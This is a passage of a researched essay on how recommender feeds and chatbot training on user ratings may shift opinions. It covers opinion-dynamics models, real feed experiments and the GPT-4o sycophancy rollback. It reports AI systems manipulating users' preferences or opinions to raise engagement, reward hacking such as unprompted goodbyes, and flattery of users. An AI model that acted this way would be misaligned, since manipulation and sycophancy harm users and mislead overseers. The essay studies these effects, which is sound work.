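Their scale runs from 0 to 1, so Joan's +0.30 becomes x = 0.65. Let s be the share of support for the toll in her sources, w the weight on her current opinion and b the strength of her bias. Her next opinion is

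(w·x + x^b·s) / (w + x^b·s + (1-x)^b·(1-s))

She multiplies the support for her side by x^b and the support for the other side by (1-x)^b. If b is 0, both factors are 1 and she takes a plain average. If b is 1 and x is 0.65, she counts support for her side at 65% of its original weight and support for the other side at 35%.

Dandekar and colleagues prove that if Joan's mix of sources never changes, her opinion settles at a stable point between the extremes when b is below 1. When b is above 1, that point becomes a threshold, and she drifts to whichever extreme is on her side of it. With b = 2, the threshold is 1-s. If only 40% of the support in her sources is for the toll (s = 0.4), the threshold is 0.60, and Joan, at 0.65, still drifts towards full support.

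They keep s fixed. Letting s follow Joan's own opinion instead shows how a mirroring feed affects a biased reader. The table gives her opinion after one step with w = 1, converted back to the scale from -1 to +1, and the value it eventually approaches.

| Bias b | Balanced sources: next step | Eventually | Mirroring sources: next step | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
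| 0.5 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.36 | +1 |
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.39 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.35 | +1 | +0.40 | +1 |

Joan needs a bias above 1 to become more extreme when her sources are balanced, but any bias above 0 is enough when they mirror her. A source at her own position is 65% for the toll and 35% against. She discounts the part against it more heavily, so the evidence she takes away favors the toll more than the source did. The rule that mirroring only entrenches opinions therefore holds only for readers who weigh evidence evenly. The long-run values are so stark because this model has no anchor. An anchor like the one in Rossi and colleagues' model would limit the drift but not eliminate it.

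Dandekar and colleagues also compare three simplified recommendation algorithms, using the red and blue books from the click rule, and find a similar split. One algorithm recommends the item with the highest relevance score, and it always makes a person's collection more lopsided. The other two pick at random something the person already likes and recommend a similar item, which makes the collection more lopsided only if the person is biased. Picking the top item is close to overshoot because it favours the majority colour. Starting from a random favourite is closer to mirroring because someone with 65% red books starts from a red one 65% of the time.

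Researchers disagree about how biased real readers are. Velez and Liu sometimes saw opinions moderate slightly after mild counterarguments, which fits a b below 1 better than a b above 1. This is somewhat reassuring about balanced news, but not about a feed that mirrors the reader's opinions.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

The recommender in Rossi and colleagues' model is myopic, meaning it optimises only for the next click, and it changes Joan's opinion only as a side effect. A recommender that maximises clicks over a whole year could change her opinion as a way to get more clicks. It might show her a few articles she ignores now if they made her click more often later.

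Moving Joan's opinion benefits the platform only if some opinions are worth more to it than others. If people like articles near their own view, and like them equally at every position, a planner that shows Joan articles that match her view already gets the best possible reaction and gains nothing by moving her. Under Rossi and colleagues' click rule, extreme readers click more, so moving her outward increases clicks, although the myopic recommender already produces most of that movement. Planning would mainly help when early clicks had sent her to the unfavourable side. A planner would steer her back, because she clicks more often when the favourable side leads.

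Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They call the second "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning that an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A myopic learner isn't rewarded for later gains, so the incentive to change users exists but is hidden from it. They add that hiding the incentive doesn't prevent the change, which may still happen by accident. Joan's feed is an example.

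Their experiments show how easily the incentive can come back. They trained 20 myopic simulated news recommenders in parallel, and every ten steps a second procedure replaced the weakest fifth with copies from the strongest fifth. Users' interests shifted faster and further than without this selection, because a recommender that had happened to make its users easier to predict was more likely to be kept and copied. The simulation assumes that showing someone a topic increases their interest in it, so some shift was bound to happen, and the finding is only that selection added to it. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Repeatedly rotating the recommenders between audiences worked as a remedy in simpler tests but did not work well here.

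*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one that plans ahead. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, especially at 270. Over time, users also adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers scored each recommender by total engagement, then scored the same chosen items by the users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

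| Recommender | Engagement | Same items judged by original tastes | Same items judged by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31% over the myopic recommender, but users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. Judged by engagement alone, the planner would have looked like the best of the three systems. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty removed most of the damage, but engagement fell 30% below the planner's and 8% below the myopic system's.

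Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and say that not every real setting will. Their users changed and became more predictable, but a direction on a circle has no neutral point, so they could not become more extreme in the way Joan might.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates political opinions. Its recommender sends each user 30 articles, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. For these users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It tested them with centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the 30, sent mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, in the second quarter, and sent left-wing articles for the rest. Right-wing users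 got the same sequence with left and right swapped, and centrists mostly got what they already liked.

The middle stage increases clicks because the simulation assumes that articles from the other side make people more partisan. Under Joan's update rule, the same articles would make her milder and the tactic would reduce clicks. Velez and Liu's finding that counterarguments hardened attitudes only when they were abusive also counts against the assumption. Even in the simulation, the tactic gained little. A crude alternative that chose sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one got similar rewards. The more worrying part of the result is that training still repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy.

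A platform could include the harm in what it maximises. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, work out how large the penalties have to be for a planner with no end date. For one reader and one topic, a stable result is guaranteed if

P + D > e²/(4s)

Here P is the penalty on extreme opinions, D the penalty on moving the reader away from where she would otherwise settle, and e and s are again the weights on engagement and on strong recommendations. Because e is squared, doubling the weight on engagement means quadrupling the penalties on the left. In one of their examples outside this limit, the engagement reward exactly cancels the penalties, so the planner has no reason to hold opinions back and they grow without bound. (Opinions in this model have no maximum.)

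P is called a penalty on polarisation, but it applies to the square of each opinion. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024), which describes a recommender that balances engagement against polarisation using only clicks, also includes a measure based on the square of each opinion. On that measure, a population entirely at +0.6 counts as polarised as one split between +0.6 and -0.6. A platform could do well on it by bringing everyone to the middle, which some people might not consider an improvement.

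Researchers disagree about how common such planners are. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning, the usual method for training them. De Pasquale and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe these methods as promising but largely experimental, and not yet widely deployed. The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that a company can select for long-term effects on users even without such planners, if it runs several myopic recommenders and keeps whichever has the best figures after three months.

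## What experiments on real feeds have found

In Rossi and colleagues' model, a feed that learns from Joan's clicks changes what she sees, and what she sees changes her opinion of the toll. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly in the United States, by altering some people's feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X and a copy of YouTube and leaving other people's feeds alone. Ranking posts by engagement clearly changes what people see. The evidence on whether it changes how they feel about political opponents is mixed, and in most trials the effect on their opinions about issues was too small to detect.

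### What people see

Experiments usually compare a platform's ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest from followed accounts, then asked the user about every tweet. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and angrier by 0.47 standard deviations.

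Milli and colleagues found that users liked the tweets in Twitter's ranking slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked the political ones less (by 0.18). The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a calmer feed that agrees with them more, which is relevant to chatbots trained on explicit ratings. However, the third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. With more to choose from, users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents.

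In the model, the recommender usually ends up favouring the reader's own side. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern by comparing the first 100 posts in several hundred users' algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. The algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also had 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one, so the algorithm made their feeds slightly less one-sided by this measure. Activists' posts fit the model better, because the algorithm boosted activists from each group's own side more than those from the other side.

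One possible reason is that people reply to posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, with those of 715 American users of X. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The model's click rule, under which people engage with what they agree with, therefore fits likes better than replies. But the sample included only about 65 replies by the users, and the study didn't test whether replying causes the mismatch.

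Real feeds are also much less one-sided than Joan's. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covers all active adult Facebook users in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. In the model, once one side leads, 95% of Joan's articles come from that side. All of her articles are about the toll, while political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw.

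### Feelings toward opponents

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on affective polarisation, the dislike of the other camp, run on X in the summer of 2024. After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension reordered participants' feeds for a week, and 1,256 people completed the study. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra ones from the participant's own side, which raised exposure by 23%.

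Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change to three years or more of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, with both confidence intervals coming close to zero. Anger and sadness also shifted by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but a later survey found no lasting change.

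The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect feelings. It is weaker evidence against engagement ranking, because hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts of all kinds got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement may still spread hostile posts along with other political ones.

Evidence about the effects of feed rankings is mixed. In Milli and colleagues' audit, tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents, but the survey asked about each tweet right after they read it. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for longer-lasting effects by moving Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election and measuring their attitudes for up to three months.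 Neither their dislike of the other party nor their political attitudes changed measurably. In a seven-week study of X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no effect on users' dislike of the other party.

These results can all be true. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post, while a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content. The reactions Milli and colleagues measured may also fade within hours.

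### Opinions on issues

Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles raising ε, the model's exploration rate. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook ranked all content from like-minded sources lower for half of the 23,377 participants. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, against 53.7% in the control group. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement content came from politically mixed sources. The researchers found no measurable change in ideological extremity, positions on issues or feelings about the other party. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight main measures.

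If we score each post from Joan's side as +1, each from the other side as -1 and the rest as 0, the change lowers her feed's average position from +0.33 to +0.08. With her weights, the model predicts that her long-run opinion will fall by 0.12. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation, twice the smallest effect the trial rules out.

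But this calculation assumes that every post in the feed, even a holiday photo, influences her opinion of the toll. If only the political posts (6.9% of the total) affect her, and her starting opinion keeps influencing her throughout, the predicted fall is only 0.016, or 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for the trial to rule out. The result is therefore strong evidence against a large influence from everything in the feed, but much weaker evidence against an influence from the political posts alone.

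The same trial offers a rough check on how opinions feed back into clicks. In the model, Joan clicks on favourable articles less often once she has become milder. But Facebook users who saw fewer like-minded posts commented on and reshared the remaining ones at a higher rate, by 0.13 standard deviations. This is not clean evidence against the loop, because the posts that remained after the downranking may have been the ones they liked most.

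For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from recommendations. Some saw an even mix of views at each step, while others saw three videos from the side they had just watched and one from the other. The second group chose videos from their own side more often, by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives.

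Their opinions barely changed. On an index from 0 to 1, one of the two minimum-wage experiments found shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The other comparisons of the two systems found no reliable effect on policy opinions. With Joan's weights, a difference of 6 to 12 points in the chosen videos would shift an opinion by about 0.02 to 0.05 on this index. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so the results are some evidence against her weights. They don't refute them, especially since participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes.

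The fourth experiment comes close to testing overshoot. Participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos, all from one side, that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating sequences had no detectable extra effect. Moderates did shift modestly depending on which side's videos they saw, so the experiment could detect persuasion. Overshoot also seems uncommon in the real YouTube recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected, where extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. But they collected these without any viewing history, so they couldn't see how YouTube adapts to a particular person.

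Among these trials, only Gauthier and colleagues found a clear change in issue opinions. They paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Chronological-feed users who were switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of policy priorities and current events. For instance, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed. People who switched the other way showed no measurable change.

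The model doesn't predict this result, since opinions moved toward one side rather than away from the middle. The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Some of them probably did move away from the middle.

Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off did nothing because of the accounts people already followed. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, 11.7% of the people who had switched to it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. The chronological feeds of those who had switched now also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. In the model, the feed tracks Joan's opinion through her clicks, but here, once she follows an account, its posts keep coming whether or not her opinion changes.

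### How much the null results count against the loop

Most of the null results on real platforms come from experiments that made feeds more neutral for people who had used ranked feeds for years. If those people had already followed the accounts that the algorithm promoted, much of its effect would have remained. Nyhan and colleagues also warn that adding like-minded content might increase polarisation more than removing it would reduce polarisation. They didn't test adding such content, for ethical reasons.

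This defence doesn't fit the model as it stands, because switching off works almost immediately there. If Joan is at +0.60 and starts getting random articles, ten of them bring her to about +0.16. Anyone who explains the Facebook results by lasting effects has to add something like a list of followed accounts to the model, or assume that opinions move much more slowly than Joan's. The asymmetry on X could also have another explanation, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

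A week on X or 23 minutes of video could easily be too short to show a gradual effect, but three months on Facebook is too short only if opinions change very slowly. At the rates above, a typical participant on Facebook saw very roughly 18 political posts a day, or 1,700 in three months. If Joan's starting opinion and each post had a combined weight of 0.001, rather than the 0.30 in the earlier examples, she would still complete 82% of her eventual change in that time. With a combined weight of 0.0001, she would complete only 16%.

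People's opinions may also have been too settled to move, particularly during a presidential election. That is plausible for opinions about party politics, but less so for opinions about something like a new toll. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that recent joiners reacted differently from longtime users to a change in their feed. One might expect such a difference if years on Facebook had already affected longtime users' opinions.

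Changing one person's feed also leaves their friends, television and other apps unchanged. Milli and colleagues add that ranking may teach people to write angrier posts, which then appear in chronological feeds too. Both groups in a trial would see those posts, so comparing the groups would miss the effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. That suggests that ranking trials miss part of the platform's influence, but people who leave also lose contact with friends and groups, so the reduction may not be due to ranking.

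The other possibility is that the model exaggerates the influence of news. It leaves out friends and colleagues, and in the examples each headline counts as much as Joan's entire starting opinion. If a headline counted a tenth as much as her starting opinion, a feed that was 95% favourable would leave her opinion only 0.08 higher than random articles would, compared with 0.45 higher with the original weighting. The loop would still exist, but few surveys would detect it.

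On balance, the trials make a strong loop unlikely for ordinary American users and familiar partisan issues, at least over a few months. They provide much less evidence about slow changes, new issues or small groups of unusually susceptible people.

### A trial that could settle it

None of these experiments compared two feeds that differed only in whether they kept learning from the user, which is what a test of the loop requires. A better trial would recruit new users and pick an issue that gets plenty of coverage but on which few people have firm views. One group would have a feed that learned from their clicks throughout, another would have the same feed but with learning stopped after two weeks, and a third would get a balanced mix. If a changed opinion shifts the recommendations further in the same direction, the first group's opinions should become more extreme than the second's.

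The researchers would need to survey everyone each month about their position, their certainty and their feelings toward opponents. They should compare how extreme people's opinions are, as well as the average opinion, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. They should also continue the surveys after the feeds return to normal, to see whether any change lasts.

A year would be a sensible minimum length for the trial, because even the slower of the two hypothetical readers above would complete about half of her eventual change by then if she saw political posts at the Facebook rate. The trial would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them, or fewer if it adjusted for their starting opinions. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough people for sessions of under half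 an hour, so a trial this long would probably need a platform's help.

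## How user ratings enter the training of chatbots

A user's thumbs-up can affect a chatbot's answers only after developers use it to train a reward model and then use that model to fine-tune the chatbot, so any effect may take weeks or months to reach her. A click on an article in her feed, by comparison, can change the next article she sees.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Choices between two answers to the same question are easier to learn from than reactions to a single answer, because only the answers differ. A thumbs-up may reflect the topic, an earlier part of the conversation or the user's good mood as well as the answer.

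Either way, the reward model reads a conversation and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. For choices between two answers, A and B, the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. When users react to a single answer instead of choosing between two, the reward model learns the probability that an answer gets that reaction.

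In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to compare two answers to the same question from reactions to single answers in unrelated conversations. They took a public set of paired choices, removed one answer from each pair, and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs.

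The company then gives the chatbot's model a prompt, such as Joan's message that the toll seems a good idea, and has it write several answers. The answers differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. The reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the best-of-N method, the company keeps the highest-scoring of N answers and trains the model to imitate it.

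Suppose the starting model agrees with Joan in 30% of its answers, and the reward model always scores agreement higher. The chance that a set of four answers includes at least one that agrees with her is 1 - 0.7⁴, or 76%. So 76% of the answers the model learns to imitate agree with her.

Pushed far enough, this process would favour whatever scores highest, including nonsense that happens to fool the reward model. Companies therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model, meaning how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise between score and distance is

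new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

If agreeing answers score one point higher and β is 0.5, the share of answers that agree with Joan rises from 30% to 76%, the same as with best of four. If β is 2, the share rises only to 41%.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues tried this on Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. Users can hold down a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. When the share of messages with hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts.

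The researchers trained the reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, even if the user had liked it but not bothered to react. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals.

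Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and help with personal writing, so answers to Joan's questions about the toll would have received few. Training on hearts could still change those answers, because the same model handles both kinds of conversation.

The researchers then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements, and their weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Training used the best of four answers and a distance penalty. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

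| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unjustified refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, but the confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

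The gains came with losses in helpfulness and safety, and the version with the highest weight also began ending conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often add one at the end of a pleasant chat. The reward model had learned to give higher scores for the goodbye itself. One user who kept typing gibberish got a cheerful farewell every time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so a chatbot can get more approval while giving people less reason to keep talking. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

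The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with users more often, or whether anyone's opinions changed. Their experiment shows that ratings from a tiny share of messages can alter a chatbot's manner for everyone, but it does not show that Joan would become keener on the toll.

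### What replaces ε

The recommender in Rossi and colleagues' model has a fixed chance, ε, of showing an article from the side that is doing worse, and it keeps that chance at 5% however badly that side does. Fine-tuning usually has no such setting, so the chatbot tries each kind of answer about as often as it already gives it. If 1% of its answers tell Joan that the toll is a bad idea, about 4% of sets of four answers include one. If only one answer in 10,000 does, one set in 2,500 includes one. Each round of fine-tuning that favours agreement makes disagreement rarer, so the chatbot tries it less often in the next round.

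A rare answer can still become the most common one if it scores well. Suppose an answer makes up 1% of the model's output at first and scores highest whenever it appears, and the model fully learns to reproduce the winners. Its share then grows to 4%, 15%, 47% and 92% over four rounds of best of four. The distance penalty restrains this growth. By the formula above, raising an answer's share from 30% to 50% takes a score advantage of 0.85β, compared with 9.2β to raise it from 0.01% to 50%.

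The penalty therefore works more like α, the pull of Joan's starting opinion, than like ε. It also helps preserve the starting model's faults, including any tendency to agree too readily. The point from which the penalty measures distance can also move. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta measured the model's distance from a running average of its initial and intermediate versions. This slows the model's drift but sets a looser limit on where it ends up.

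The number of samples, N, has no close counterpart in the recommender. With more samples, the system tries more options but still keeps only the best, so exploration and exploitation increase together. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tested this with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In conversations with simulated users, choosing the better of two answers raised the predicted share of users who would return by 1 percentage point. Choosing the best of 64 raised it by 3.7 points, with no sign of the gains levelling off. In Rossi and colleagues' model, by contrast, more exploration reduces clicks once one side has established its lead.

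The training method also affects how far a model can move from its original behavior. In the method that takes less computation, Zhu and colleagues train a model on the best and worst of a fixed set of its own answers, which mostly changes how often it does things it already did. When they instead let the model keep writing new answers and getting scores during training, its average answer grew from 116 to 253 words, with little added content.

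Perhaps the most important difference is where the feedback on experiments comes from. When a feed shows Joan an unusual article, it learns from her response. In fine-tuning, the reward model scores nearly all the trial answers, and no user sees them. This costs little and spares people many bad answers, but a mistake in the reward model can go unnoticed until the new version is live.

A reward model trained on data from user conversations scored answers from the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot characters higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure. With real users, however, engagement per active user was 2.9% lower. Nie and colleagues concluded that their training had fitted the model too closely to the reward model's errors. They now aim for a figure of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit.

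Some habits become more common during training even when the reward model can't detect them. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Agreement might spread in the same way if the training conversations contain a lot of it, though they didn't test that.

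### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings going wrong is an April update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on reward signals such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

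OpenAI's standard tests gave good results before the release, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. The company sided with the users who had liked the model and completed the release on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

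OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the ratings.

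OpenAI's first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as an established part of training, so the April update added a further signal rather than introducing ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is more definite. It reports that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

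Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version, which OpenAI restored. The signal added in April can't explain the sycophancy of that earlier version. But the March version is also a poor example of a model trained without user approval. According to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such data could make the model unsafe.

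### Choosing which model to release

User approval influenced GPT-4o first as a training signal and then as a reason to release one version over another. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave the test results more weight and released it.

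This second route can work even if no ratings enter the training. If some candidates agree with users more readily than others, and users like agreement, releasing the most popular candidate favours agreement. Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulated recommenders when they kept copying the most successful ones.

Choosing among finished models is a form of best-of-N with a small N, so each choice applies only modest selection pressure. But the choice can be based on outcomes that a reward model predicts badly, such as whether users return the following week. It can also favor a trait that nobody at the company has noticed or measured.

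A reward model can also help developers choose which version to release. Han and colleagues used theirs to score ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none directly trained to earn hearts, on 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. The researchers propose blocking any release whose score predicts a loss of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

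Nie and colleagues describe repeated selection in the most detail. Meta released eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025 and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. Seven of the eight increased both how often people engaged, by up to 8.8%, and how much they engaged when they did, by up to 19.4%. Across all 15 versions, including those before the public launch, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

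These engineers openly aimed for engagement but distrusted users' ratings. They found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and seldom to a clarifying question, even a useful one. A model trained directly on these ratings would learn to flatter, and to answer at length instead of asking. So they used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up, or write again within ten minutes, only to help rank sampled answers for the training data. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers, so a company can keep users' ratings out of the main reward and still optimise for what holds people's attention.

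In the same project, Meta released a new version roughly once a month and used people's conversations with each version to help train the next. It also trained two otherwise identical models, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from older versions. The first produced 10.6% more engagement per active user. The conversations come from the whole user base, though, so Joan's own contribution is tiny.

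### What companies say they aim for

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable, since people return to useful tools, but they also return to chatbots that flatter them. A/B tests on return visits can't distinguish between these reasons, and HH had done well on that measure.

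Commercial pressure soon increased. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal article in Low, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He wanted it to lead LM Arena, a site where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. A person who had worked on the model said that such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that the chatbot can be warm without becoming overly agreeable. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company still missed its target of a billion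 weekly users by the end of 2025.

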